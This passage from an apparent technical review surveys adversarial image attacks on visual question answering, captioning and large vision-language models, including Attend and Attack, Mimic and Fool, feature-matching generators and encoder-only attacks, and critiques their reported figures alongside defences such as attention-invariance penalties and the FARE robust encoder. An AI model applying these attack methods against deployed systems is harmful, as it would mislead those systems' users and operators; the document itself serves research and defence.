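The overall accuracy should be the average of the four types, weighted by how common they are. Agrawal and colleagues report that 38.4% of the questions have yes/no answers, 12.3% have numbers, and 9.0% begin with "what color", which leaves 40.3% for the rest. With these shares, the row for the unattacked model averages

$$0.384\times66.8+0.123\times31.7+0.090\times62.3+0.403\times41.2\approx51.8,$$

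which is more than nine points below the printed 61.1. The same calculation for the five attacks comes within about a point of the printed totals, including 33.9 for Attend and Attack against 33.4. The shares are therefore about right, and the error is in the first row.

The overall score is probably correct, since it agrees with the 61.0% that Kazemi and Elqursh reported for their model. The score for yes/no questions looks too low, because always answering "yes" scored 70.8% on them in Agrawal and colleagues' tests. If the overall score is right and the yes/no score is wrong, the ranking of the attacks and the overall drop still hold, but the drops for individual question types, including the tiny one for counting, are unreliable.

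### The effectiveness-to-noise ratio

Sharma and colleagues argued that a good measure should reward an attack for adding little noise. They proposed the attack effectiveness-to-noise ratio (ENR),

$$\mathrm{ENR}=\frac{\text{relative fall in accuracy}}{\text{average noise per pixel value}}.$$

Attend and Attack has a relative fall of 27.7/61, or 0.454, and reported noise of 0.0048, which gives a ratio of about 94.6. The next-best attack scored 0.996.

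Almost all of this gap comes from the denominator, noise. The strongest attack's relative reduction in accuracy is 2.3 times the weakest's, while the noise figures differ by a factor of about 140. The Carlini-Wagner attack came second on ENR despite doing the least damage to overall accuracy. An attack with noise of 0.0048 could beat its ENR by lowering the model's accuracy by just 0.3 of a percentage point.

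An attacker can also raise the ratio by shrinking the perturbation. The paper defines noise as the mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}[(x'-x)^2]$. If the damage from small perturbations is proportional to the size of the change, halving every change halves the numerator and quarters the denominator, so the ENR doubles. An attacker could repeat this until the perturbation had almost no effect but a very high ENR.

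The size of the noise is unclear. Sharma and colleagues scale pixel values from 0 to 1. Their formula squares the change, but their text calls the result the average noise per pixel, which could mean the mean absolute change. The next table converts both readings to steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, taking the square root for the squared change.

| Attack | Reported noise | If mean absolute change | If mean square |
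|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM | about 0.68 | 173 | 210 |
| Carlini-Wagner | about 0.2 | 51 | 114 |
| Attend and Attack | 0.0048 | 1.2 | 18 |

A perturbation averaging one step would be invisible, but an 18-step perturbation could well be noticeable, so the claim that the altered images look the same depends on which reading is right.

The baseline noise figures are implausible on either reading. A mid-grey value can't move by more than 128 steps before it reaches black or white, so an ordinary photograph can't have a root-mean-square change of 210. An average change of 173 steps would be possible but would leave little of the picture. MI-FGSM, which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced, keeps every change within $\epsilon$, as I-FGSM does, so an average of 0.68 requires an $\epsilon$ at least that large. Kwak and colleagues' bound is 16 steps, or 0.063.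 The baseline noise is also more than three times the maximum of 0.2 that Sharma and colleagues say they allowed.

The baseline noise may have been measured on the 0-to-255 scale. The FGSM family would then change pixel values by less than one step, which would explain why these attacks were fairly weak. But if Attend and Attack's noise was also on that scale, its root-mean-square change would be 0.07 of a step, about an eighth of what Show-and-Fool needed on a captioning model. No single scale makes all the figures believable, so the ratio of 94.6 to 0.996 is weak evidence of which attack uses noise more efficiently.

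### A weak baseline

The Carlini-Wagner result is also suspicious. In the formulas that Sharma and colleagues print, that attack and their own minimise the same objective, the size of the perturbation minus $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches separately for each image and could in principle find any perturbation that their generator produces. With the same $\lambda$ and a thorough enough search, it should reach an objective value at least as low. Instead, it added about 40 times as much noise and lowered accuracy less than half as far. The search probably stopped too early, got stuck or used unsuitable settings.

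The attack also uses cross-entropy instead of the logit margin that Carlini and Wagner recommended. Unlike the margin, cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger perturbation after the answer has changed. Xiaojun Xu and colleagues used a margin and forced a chosen answer in about 94% of attempts on two other VQA models. Forcing a chosen answer is harder than spoiling the correct one, so a well-tuned attack would very likely have done much better here.

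### Does it matter where the perturbation goes?

Even a fair comparison with these baselines couldn't show that attention made the difference, because Attend and Attack also has a trained generator, which the baselines lack. To isolate the effect of attention, Sharma and colleagues would have had to train the same generator on the unweighted features, or on features weighted by a map from another image, and they report no such test.

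Sharma and colleagues' direct evidence consists of examples. In one, the VQA model was asked "What is in the top right corner?" about a photograph where the answer was "tree". It still answered correctly after the FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks, but answered "coca-cola" after I-FGSM, "chips" after MI-FGSM and "pole" after Attend and Attack. Sharma and colleagues observed that the attacks that distorted the attention map were typically the ones that changed the answer. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM did both without using the map, so an attacker doesn't need it to distort the model's attention.

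An attack can also succeed without perturbing the attended region. Chaturvedi and Garain's attack, which changes only the background, always succeeded on CLEVR when the target was in the right category, and it also had a high success rate for such targets on photographs from VQA 2.0. A convolutional encoder mixes information from neighbouring areas, so a change to the background can alter the features of the object next to it.

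Kwak and colleagues ran the missing comparison on large vision-language models in 2026. Their attack, SAGA, uses one attention map from an open model to choose 30 regions of the image and alters them in turn, starting with the most-attended ones and spending ten of its 300 rounds on each. It optimises the image against separate open encoders and relies on transfer to the target model. An attack counts as successful if a language model rates the new caption's similarity to the target text above 0.5.

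To test placement, Kwak and colleagues kept the schedule and changed only the choice of regions:

| Regions altered | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Most attended | 51.8% | 64.8% |
| Random | 47.2% | 62.9% |
| Least attended | 46.2% | 60.5% |

Using attention to place the perturbation beat random placement by only 4.6 and 1.9 percentage points. If each figure comes from all 1,000 images in the study, the second gap is small enough to be due to chance. The regions grow from stage to stage, so those in the three versions probably overlap towards the end, which would hide some of the effect.

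Spreading the changes out mattered more. When Kwak and colleagues kept the attack on a single most-attended region throughout, average success on four models fell from 49% to 35%. This fits the softmax example, where suppressing one region shifts its attention to the next. SAGA also needed less noise than the strongest earlier attacks that place their changes at random, but its average absolute change was only about 15% smaller. Attend and Attack's figures imply a reduction of more than 97% compared with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which seems far more than placement could provide.

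This suggests that an attention map is mildly useful for placing the perturbation, and that most of *Attend and Attack*'s success probably came from its trained generator. Two later attacks on captioning models, *AICAttack* and *Ask, Attend, Attack*, also use attention to choose where to alter an image, without access to the model's internals.

### Training the attention map to stay still

A year later, three of the same researchers tried to protect VQA models by making their attention less sensitive to the image. Sharma, Kalra and Morency (2019), in *Induced Attention Invariance*, added a penalty to the training loss. Writing $s_i$ for the raw attention score at location $i$, before softmax, and $n$ for the number of locations, the penalty is

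$$L_{\text{IAI}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x}\right\|_2^2\right],\qquad L_{\text{robust}}=L+\lambda L_{\text{IAI}},$$

where $L$ is the ordinary VQA loss. The derivative measures how much a score changes when a pixel does. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the score at location $i$ can change by at most about $\|\partial s_i/\partial x\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$, so smaller derivatives leave the attacker less room to move the map. This holds only close to the images where the derivatives are small.

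The penalty applies to the scores rather than the weights because softmax makes the weights depend on one another. A model could also satisfy a penalty on the weights by making its maps extremely peaked, because the slope of a weight with respect to its own score, $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$, is almost zero when $\alpha_i$ is close to 1. Its scores would remain as easy to move as before.

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) had earlier applied the idea to image classification, penalising the derivatives of a classifier's output with respect to its input. The resulting classifiers resisted adversarial examples made for other networks. The new penalty protects an intermediate step instead of the output.

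Sharma and colleagues used VQA 2.0 to test it on three models: Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer; Attention on Attention; and Bilinear Attention Networks. They retrained the first model from scratch and fine-tuned the other two. The last column gives the relative fall in accuracy, averaged over the three attacks.

| Model | Penalty | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
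| Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer | No | 60.1 | 48.0 | 40.3 | 41.5 | 28.0% |
| | Yes | 59.3 | 54.5 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 12.1% |
| Attention on Attention | No | 64.5 | 50.4 | 47.5 | 47.3 | 24.9% |
| | Yes | 63.8 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 11.8% |
| Bilinear Attention Networks | No | 70.1 | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 18.2% |
| | Yes | 69.5 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 8.4% |

The penalty more than halved the damage on every model and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one point. This is a controlled comparison, unlike the evidence for Attend and Attack, because the models in each pair differ mainly in the penalty.

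Sharma and colleagues also measured how an MI-FGSM attack changed the attention maps. The undefended models' maps became more diffuse and correlated less with the originals. With the penalty, both measures stayed closer to their values without an attack.

A stable map isn't necessarily a good one, though. A model whose attention map didn't depend on the image would have a penalty of zero and a perfect correlation. It might not lose much accuracy either, because attention had improved Kazemi and Elqursh's model only modestly. Testing whether the defended maps still highlight the right object would settle this, but Sharma and colleagues show only one example.

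The undefended results bear on the strange noise figures from 2018. Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer fell to 48.0%, 40.3% and 41.5% under the three attacks, almost exactly the 47.9%, 40.8% and 41.6% in the earlier paper, which suggests that the settings were the same. With the penalty, the model still scored 54.5% under FGSM, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' best model without an image reached only 50.4%, on a dataset that was easier to answer from the question alone. The attacked pictures must therefore have remained legible, which is hard to reconcile with an average change of 173 brightness steps.

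### An attacker who knows about the defence

The three attacks were standard, and Sharma and colleagues didn't adapt them to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already called for adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, published in February 2019, the same year as the penalty, described tests with non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility".

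One reason for such warnings is gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients less useful to attacks without removing the adversarial examples. A penalty on derivatives could do this by flattening the scores only very close to each image. The results don't show the crudest form of masking, in which a single-step attack does better than an iterative one, but they can't rule out subtler forms.

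*Obfuscated Gradients* also suggests scoring a defence on each image by the attack that does the most damage. Averaging over attacks, as Sharma and colleagues did, makes the defence look stronger. On Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer, the average fall with the penalty was 12.1%, but I-FGSM alone caused a fall of 14.3%. Using the most damaging attack for each image would give a fall at least that large.

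The penalty directly limits the first sum, the movement of attention, but not the second, the change in the features themselves. An adaptive attack could therefore leave the attention map as it is and alter the features at the attended locations. FGSM and its variants already do this to some extent because they follow the gradient of the final answer, but a proper test would need more steps, several starting points and a loss on those features.

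In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. All thirteen had been tested much more carefully than the attention penalty, with attempts at an adaptive evaluation. Sharma and colleagues could have tested the penalty more strongly by retraining Attend and Attack's generator against the defended models, but they left their own attack out of the comparison.

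## Attacking only the image encoder

A caption decoder and the part of a VQA model that picks the answer both work from the encoder's features, not the image itself. Two images with identical features must therefore produce the same caption and the same answers to the same questions, however different they look. An attacker who has only the encoder can exploit this by altering one image so that its features match another's, ignoring the language part of the system.

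There is a simpler idea, which is to fool the encoder as a classifier and hope that the caption follows. It works badly.

### Why a wrong label doesn't give a wrong caption

Chen and colleagues took 800 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly and gave each a random target label. The iterative gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack both made Inception-v3 predict the target label every time. Chen and colleagues then passed the altered images to Show-and-Tell, which uses Inception-v3 as its encoder. They counted a caption as a success if it contained any word from the target label or from the categories up to five levels above it, so "food" counted for a broccoli label. Even so, the gradient sign images succeeded only 34.5% of the time and the Carlini-Wagner images 22.4%. Show-and-Fool produced whole target sentences 95.8% of the time, with a smaller average perturbation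 than either.

The gap arises because the two attacks have to change different things. A classifier's last layer computes a logit for each label as a weighted sum of the features. Suppose an encoder outputs two features for a photograph of a dog, 4.0 for fur and 0 for wheels, and the logits are 1 × fur for "dog" and 5 × wheels for "bus". Raising the wheels feature to 0.9 gives "bus" a logit of 4.5 against 4.0 for "dog", so the label flips. But the features are now (4.0, 0.9), which is close to the original dog and far from a real bus at, say, (0, 4.0). A decoder with its own weights, learned from captions, may well still write "dog".

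Real encoders leave much more room for this. Inception-v3 has 2,048 features before its last layer and ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so the features can vary in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Moving the features in those directions does not help an attack on the label, but the decoder uses all 2,048 features.

*FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) examined what information about the original image remains after a label attack. It used feature inversion, which searches for an image that would produce a given set of features. For an image altered to get a wrong label, the reconstruction looked much like the one for the clean photograph. The original label also stayed fairly high in the ranking, at about 92nd out of 1,000 on average after an attack that pushed Inception-v3 towards its least likely label.

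"FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack" introduces an attack that does not use the label. At every layer and location, it averages the clean image's activations across channels, then lowers the activations that were above that average and raises those that were below it. After the attack, the label the classifier had originally predicted ranked about 669th.

The difference was much larger in captions. Ganeshan and colleagues built adversarial images using only the ImageNet version of Inception-v3, changing no pixel value by more than 8 brightness steps, and gave them to Show-and-Tell. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption with human ones and gives more weight to informative phrases. Clean images scored 103, images from three label attacks scored 47 to 49, FDA images scored 4.9, and pure white noise scored 2.8.

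On Inception-v3, FDA moved the final features an average cosine distance of 0.55 from the clean features, not much further than the 0.41 to 0.51 of the label attacks. The direction of the change evidently mattered more than its size.

Show-and-Tell's copy of Inception-v3 was trained for another two million steps on captions, so its weights differ from those of the ImageNet classifier. If Chen and colleagues attacked the classifier's original weights, this mismatch could explain some of their failures. FDA had the same mismatch and still ruined the captions, though ruining a caption is easier than making the model produce a chosen one. Chen and colleagues concluded that captioning models are inherently harder to attack than classifiers, but their test supports only the narrower claim that an attack on the classification layer misses most of what the decoder uses.

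### A meaningless image with a sensible caption

Feature matching predates the attacks on captioning. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a method by Sabour and colleagues, who altered a source image until its features in a classifier's hidden layer matched those of a chosen target image. When they reconstructed images from the altered features, the results resembled the target, whereas Ganeshan and colleagues found the opposite for label attacks. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) used the same kind of loss, the Euclidean distance between two sets of features.

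Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, brought the idea to captioning and VQA. Writing $f$ for the encoder, $x$ for the original photograph and $d$ for the number of features, their attack solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\frac{1}{d}\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2^2,$$

while keeping pixel values in the valid range. Nothing in the loss refers to a caption, a question or an answer. Nothing keeps $x'$ close to any photograph, either. The search starts from an image whose values are all zero and runs for 1,000 or 2,000 steps of Adam.

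The original photograph gives a loss of zero, but the search is very unlikely to find it, because a CNN discards spatial detail from layer to layer and many different images end up with nearly the same features. The resulting images look like coloured noise. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, they scored below 0.001 on average against the photographs they imitated.

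Unlike most attacks, which try to change the output while keeping the picture, Mimic and Fool replaces the picture and tries to preserve the output. In one example, Show-and-Tell described both a photograph and its noisy imitation as a cat lying on a blanket on a bed. A person would notice such an image at once, which limits the attack's practical use, but it directly tests whether matching the features is enough to reproduce the output.

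Chaturvedi and Garain ran the attack on 1,000 MSCOCO validation images and three models with different encoders. They required the caption to match the original's word for word, which it did for 74.0% of images on Show-and-Tell and 81.0% on Show-Attend-and-Tell. On the VQA model N2NMN, the answer stayed the same for 87.1% of image-question pairs.

For N2NMN, they excluded 1,707 of the 5,208 pairs, almost a third, because the blank starting image already gave the same answer as the photograph, which reflected the language prior more than the attack. The attack succeeded on 3,049 of the remaining 3,501 pairs (87%). Including the excluded pairs could have raised the success rate to about 91%.

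If identical features guarantee identical output, the failures must come from features that were close but not equal. A small difference can change the output when two words are almost equally likely. The failed captions still shared much of their wording with the originals, with METEOR scores of 0.32 on Show-and-Tell and 0.37 on Show-Attend-and-Tell. A one-word answer gives small differences fewer chances to change the output, which may explain N2NMN's higher success rate.

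The number of features the attacker has to match doesn't explain the ranking. The attack did better against Show-Attend-and-Tell, which uses 100,352 features, than against Show-and-Tell, which uses only 2,048. The attacker can adjust about 131 pixel values per feature for Show-and-Tell, but only 1.5 for Show-Attend-and-Tell.

One noisy image can also work for many questions, whereas Xiaojun Xu and colleagues' attack needs a new image for each question. When the noisy image imitated a photograph of several people, N2NMN gave the intended answers to three questions. It answered "4" for the number of hands, "school" for the type of place, and "no" when asked if the photo was recent. For the blank image, it answered "1", "kitchen" and "yes".

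### One photograph, many captions

One Image Many Outputs, a variant of the attack, starts from an ordinary photograph of a food container instead of a blank image. It alters the photograph slightly to bring its features closer to those of another picture, so a viewer still sees food while the model describes, for instance, a street. This is a familiar kind of targeted attack, but it doesn't use the decoder.

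The loss does not penalise the size of the change, so Chaturvedi and Garain limited the change by halving the initial learning rate and stopping after 300 to 500 steps. They also ran earlier white-box attacks from the same starting photograph. The table gives success rates in per cent and the root-mean-square change in brightness steps, the latter converted from the signal-to-noise ratios they report.

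| Model | Mimic and Fool | One Image Many Outputs | Change | White-box attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Tell | 74.0 | 56.9 | 16 | 95.1 (Show-and-Fool) | 0.6 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | 81.0 | 50.3 | 13 | 82.1 (SVM method) | 2 |
| N2NMN | 87.1 | 72.8 | 11 | 100.0 (Xu and colleagues) | 5 |

On Show-and-Tell, Chaturvedi and Garain's noise was about 27 times as large as Show-and-Fool's and had a much lower success rate, though they describe it as minimal. A white-box attack can stop as soon as the model writes the target sentence, but an attacker without the decoder can't tell when that happens and has to match every feature, including those that don't affect the sentence.

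The encoder-only attack is much faster on captions, taking about 8 seconds per image compared with 178 for Show-and-Fool. For VQA, Chaturvedi and Garain's timings show a modest saving, although they claim a huge one because one image covers every question. The variant took 36.5 seconds per image on N2NMN. The white-box attack took 8.8 seconds per question, or about 46 seconds per image, since images in this sample have 5.2 questions on average. The full version of Mimic and Fool, with 2,000 steps on this encoder, would take about 146 seconds per image.

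The attacker needs the right encoder. Chaturvedi and Garain took the 1,000 images made for Show-and-Tell and gave them to Show-Attend-and-Tell, which had a different encoder. Show-Attend-and-Tell produced only 15 distinct captions, all of which fit the food photograph. When Show-and-Tell was given 1,000 images made for Show-Attend-and-Tell, only 32 led to a caption that didn't fit the food.

The success rate also falls when the attacker has the right architecture but the wrong weights, though the paper gives no figure. Both captioning models used fine-tuned encoders, and the attack used the fine-tuned weights, which an attacker would normally get only with the rest of the model. N2NMN used a public CNN unchanged, so its test fits the gray-box setting best of the three.

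*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) tested how much access to a public image encoder helps an attacker on a different task, detecting hateful memes from their picture and text. Some of the detectors used a public encoder without retraining it. An attacker with only this encoder moved the features of a meme's picture towards those of a harmless counterpart and flipped 45% of the correct classifications. Full access raised this to 98%, while random noise of the same size flipped 5% to 8%. For detectors that had retrained their encoder, an attacker needed the training data and a substitute model to do about as well.

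### An encoder that discards nothing

Mimic and Fool seems to depend on the encoder losing information. Chaturvedi and Garain therefore tried it on i-RevNet, an invertible network that turns an image's 150,528 values into 150,528 features. No two images have the same features, so a perfect imitation is impossible.

The attack started from one photograph and imitated 100 others from 41 classes, with a limit on how much each pixel value could change. It succeeded on 86% of them with a limit of 2 brightness steps, 99% with 5 and 100% with 10.

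An invertible encoder can't give two different images identical features, but it can give them very similar ones. For example, the function $f(x)=x/1000$ is invertible, yet it maps 0 and 100 to 0 and 0.1. If a network shrinks differences in some directions this way, the attacker can find a near match that works almost as well as an exact one.

However, the experiment tested image classification, where many different sets of features get the same label. An imitation close enough to keep the label "ice bear" might not be close enough to keep a ten-word caption, so the rates can't be compared with those for captioning.

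### Training a generator to copy features

Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, pursued the same goal as One Image Many Outputs with a trained generator. The attacker picks a source class, such as photographs of one kind of object, and a single target image from another class. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The generator turns a fixed random pattern into a perturbation, which the attack scales by a factor $\epsilon$ and adds to a source image.
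2. A pre-trained CNN without its classification layer computes features for the altered source image and for the target image.
3. The gradient of the squared distance between the two sets of features shows how to improve the altered image.
4. The generator's weights change so that its output moves towards the improved perturbation.

Aafaq and colleagues call this a generative adversarial network (GAN), with the CNN as the discriminator. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator learns to tell real samples from generated ones. Here the CNN only measures features, so the method is closer to a feature-matching attack that uses a generator. The loss printed for the last step takes the logarithm of pixel changes, which is undefined when the changes are negative, so the code must compute something slightly different.

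As described, the generator receives the random pattern but not the source photograph, so once trained it would add the same perturbation to every photograph in the class. This is harder than fitting a perturbation to each image, so the results are more impressive than they appear from the success rates alone.

Aafaq and colleagues compared the caption for the altered image with the model's caption for the target image. They counted exact matches and METEOR scores above 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, the thresholds that Xiaojun Xu and colleagues had used. The table gives success rates as percentages for the smallest and largest perturbations.

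| Success criterion | Show-and-Tell: smallest | Largest | Show-Attend-and-Tell: smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR above 0.15 | 71.3 | 90.1 | 74.6 | 95.3 |
| METEOR above 0.20 | 64.1 | 81.9 | 69.5 | 86.7 |
| METEOR above 0.25 | 50.4 | 73.5 | 58.6 | 81.5 |
| Exact match | 31.9 | 64.1 | 39.3 | 66.7 |

The lowest threshold is as lenient here as it was for region descriptions. "A dog that is laying down on ground" passed it when the target was a black and white dog sitting next to a bottle. The exact matches are stronger evidence, and 64.1% is a high rate for an attack that uses no knowledge of the decoder.

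Aafaq and colleagues attribute the better results on Show-Attend-and-Tell to its decoder, which receives image features at every word. The perturbations were also larger there, which could account for the difference. Their average $L_2$ norm for exact matches at the largest setting was 10.65, compared with 6.56 on Show-and-Tell. One Image Many Outputs did slightly better on Show-and-Tell, so there is no consistent ranking to explain.

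They also compared their attack with Chen and colleagues' two classifier attacks on Show-and-Tell, and reported success rates of 66.7% against 34.5% and 22.4%. The 66.7% is actually their result on Show-Attend-and-Tell, and the correct figure for Show-and-Tell is 64.1%. The comparison still favors their attack, since they required an exact sentence, while Chen and colleagues required only a related word. At the smallest setting, their attack produced exact matches 31.9% of the time with an average norm of 1.76, while the Carlini-Wagner attack reached its 22.4% with a norm of 2.87.

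Aafaq and colleagues also varied the decoder, training two plain captioning models that differed only in the size of the LSTM's hidden state, 512 or 2,048 numbers. The smallest perturbation cut the CIDEr score from 77.0 to 23.6 on one and from 67.9 to 18.8 on the other. The larger decoder didn't prevent the drop because a decoder can't recover information that is missing from the image features.

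Chaturvedi and Garain attacked captioning systems through the visual encoder alone two years before Aafaq and colleagues, who state that they were the first to do so. They reported exact-match results on the same two captioning models, and One Image Many Outputs controls the caption as Aafaq and colleagues' attack does, by copying the features of a target image. Ganeshan and colleagues had also used only an encoder to ruin Show-and-Tell's captions in 2019. Aafaq and colleagues added the generator and a more graded measure of success.

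### The same attack on a transformer

In *I See Dead People*, Lapid and Sipper (2023) went back to optimising each image instead of training a generator, which they considered computationally demanding and unstable. They attacked ViT-GPT2, which they describe as the most used image-to-text model on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It replaces the CNN with a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a set of patches, and the LSTM with the language model GPT-2. The attack maximises the cosine similarity between the altered image's features and the target image's, while penalising and bounding the perturbation.

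The published examples include exact target captions, but Lapid and Sipper give no success rate. They used a CLIP similarity score to measure how well the new caption fitted the original image. In the targeted test with the smallest bound, the score fell from 0.261 to 0.161. This shows that the caption no longer described the original image, but it does not measure how often the caption described the target.

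The scores before the attack are also puzzling because they range from 0.261 to 0.364 across the different bounds, although the bound shouldn't affect unaltered images. Each score is an average over 1,000 images, so chance can't explain such a spread.

The altered images also fooled the copy of ViT-GPT2 that Hugging Face hosts, which produced the same captions as the copy on Lapid and Sipper's own machine. The gray-box assumption held in practice here because anyone could download the encoder.

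### Large vision-language models

Many large vision-language models reuse a public encoder, often CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. CLIP outputs one vector, called a patch token, for each patch of the image, and a class token that summarises the whole image. The language model usually takes the patch tokens as input.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the earlier contrast between labels and features inside this encoder too. The attack tried to push an image's features away from those of the clean version, changing no pixel value by more than 4 brightness steps. Attacking only the class token, which summarizes the image, lowered the CIDEr score of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, from 115.5 to 25.5. Attacking only the patch tokens lowered it to 7.1. Attacking both lowered it to 10.5, so adding the class token made the attack slightly weaker than attacking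 the patch tokens alone.

The choice of distance mattered even more. With the Euclidean distance, as in Mimic and Fool, the score fell only to 39.6. Mei and colleagues suggest that large changes in a few features can satisfy the Euclidean loss even if the next layer is insensitive to those features, while optimizing cosine similarity changes the direction of the whole vector.

They also prove that a linear layer between the encoder and the language model can't cancel the attack. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $\sigma_{\min}$ its smallest singular value, the factor by which it shrinks vectors in the direction it shrinks most, then

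$$\|\Delta z_m\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z_v\|,$$

where $\Delta z_v$ is the change in the encoder's output and $\Delta z_m$ the change in what the language model receives. The bound is useful only if $\sigma_{\min}$ is well above zero, and it doesn't show that the words will change.

Across three models, the average captioning score fell by 94.5%. The 75.7% fall that Mei and colleagues quote for question answering comes from TextVQA, a dataset about text in images. On VQAv2, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 36.3%, a relative drop of 45.2%. A language model can still guess many VQAv2 answers from the question alone. *PA-Attack* (2026) later reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's captioning score to 4.1, also by attacking only the encoder.

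All of these attacks only had to ruin the output. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested both this and targeted attacks on four open models, and found it much harder to make a model describe a chosen image. For the targeted attacks, they paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a random target image and altered the photograph over 50 steps to reduce the mean squared error between the two images' features. A language model then judged whether the new description fit the target image.

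| Model | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41–47% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.4–99.8% | 26–30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94–98% | 9–25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93–97% | about 2% |

The ranges cover bounds from 13 to 51 brightness steps, which is generous by the standards of this literature.

The low success rate of Zini and colleagues' targeted attack on Phi-3.5-Vision is at least as likely to come from a weak attack as from the high robustness they credit to the model. The attack used only 50 steps and a Euclidean loss, and its success rate didn't rise at all when the perturbation bound quadrupled, which suggests that the search was stuck. Arokiaraj and colleagues ran the encoder-only stage of their attack for 500 steps and still failed on most images, so copying a target's features through a modern encoder may be a poor way to make a model produce a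 particular sentence.

### Hardening the encoder

If an attack works by moving features, a natural defence is an encoder whose features stay put. FARE, a version of CLIP from 2024, applies the attacker's loss in reverse. Writing $f_0$ for the original encoder and $f$ for the new one, training solves

$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

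The inner step finds the perturbation that moves the features most, and the outer step trains the encoder to undo that shift. The training needs no labels. Because the new features stay close to the old ones, a model can replace its encoder with FARE without retraining, as *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) points out.

Mei and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with both encoders, attacking each one directly with a bound of 8 steps. The captioning score fell from 115.5 to 3.7 with CLIP and from 102.4 to 48.6 with FARE. FARE protected the model but lowered its score on clean images by 13 points.

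Publishing a robust encoder also helps attackers somewhat. Mei and colleagues made images against FARE that cut the captioning score of MiniGPT-4, which has a different encoder, from 96.7 to 8.9. Images made against ordinary CLIP cut it only to 55.2. The researchers explain that small, fragile changes don't move FARE's features, so an attack on FARE has to find changes that disturb other encoders too.

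Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested the defence against stronger attacks that used the whole model's gradients. The table gives CIDEr scores on MSCOCO for LLaVA with different encoders and a bound of 8 steps. The ensemble attack runs against several correct captions in turn and concentrates on the images that are harder to attack.

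| Encoder | No attack | Single attack | Ensemble attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| ImageNet classifier with adversarial training | 77.3 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |

AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on adversarial images from the start, using image-text pairs from the web, whereas FARE adjusts an already trained CLIP. The two are the same size, so capacity doesn't explain the gap, though the amount of training data might. Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's original features limits how robust FARE can become. Without that constraint, the language model has to be trained with the new encoder. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) had also trained a CLIP-type encoder this way from scratch and reported robustness gains of about 30% on captioning and 20% on VQA over earlier defences.

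Malik and colleagues then tried adversarial training on the rest of the model, which added a little protection to a robust encoder but couldn't replace one. With ordinary CLIP, the training cut the average captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the ensemble attack still reduced the score to zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the captioning score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and VQA accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%.

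The robust encoder also resisted attacks better when the attacker wanted a particular caption. On 25 images with three target captions each, attacks on LLaVA with CLIP almost always succeeded. FARE resisted some of them at a bound of 4 steps and few at 8, while AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed them at both bounds.

A defence that needs less computation adds random noise to each image before the model processes it. Malik and colleagues found that this moved the features of attacked images back towards the clean ones. With ordinary CLIP, the average cosine similarity between the two rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The benefit remained when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies, but not when a fully white-box attacker adapted to the defence.

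## Attacks without access to the model, and printed patches

An attacker without access to the encoder or decoder can craft images that fool another model and rely on them to fool the target too, or send altered images to the target and learn from its outputs. A printed patch must also work after a camera has photographed it.

### From one captioning model to another

Chen and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs so that Show-and-Tell would write a target sentence, kept those for which it wrote that sentence exactly, and gave them to Show-Attend-and-Tell. They measured how similar the second model's caption was to the target, rather than requiring an exact match, because two models often describe even the same clean photograph in different words. The table gives BLEU-4 scores for four of their nine settings of the constant $c$ and the logit margin.

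| Margin | $c$ | Average $L_2$ | Similarity to the target | Similarity to the clean image's caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
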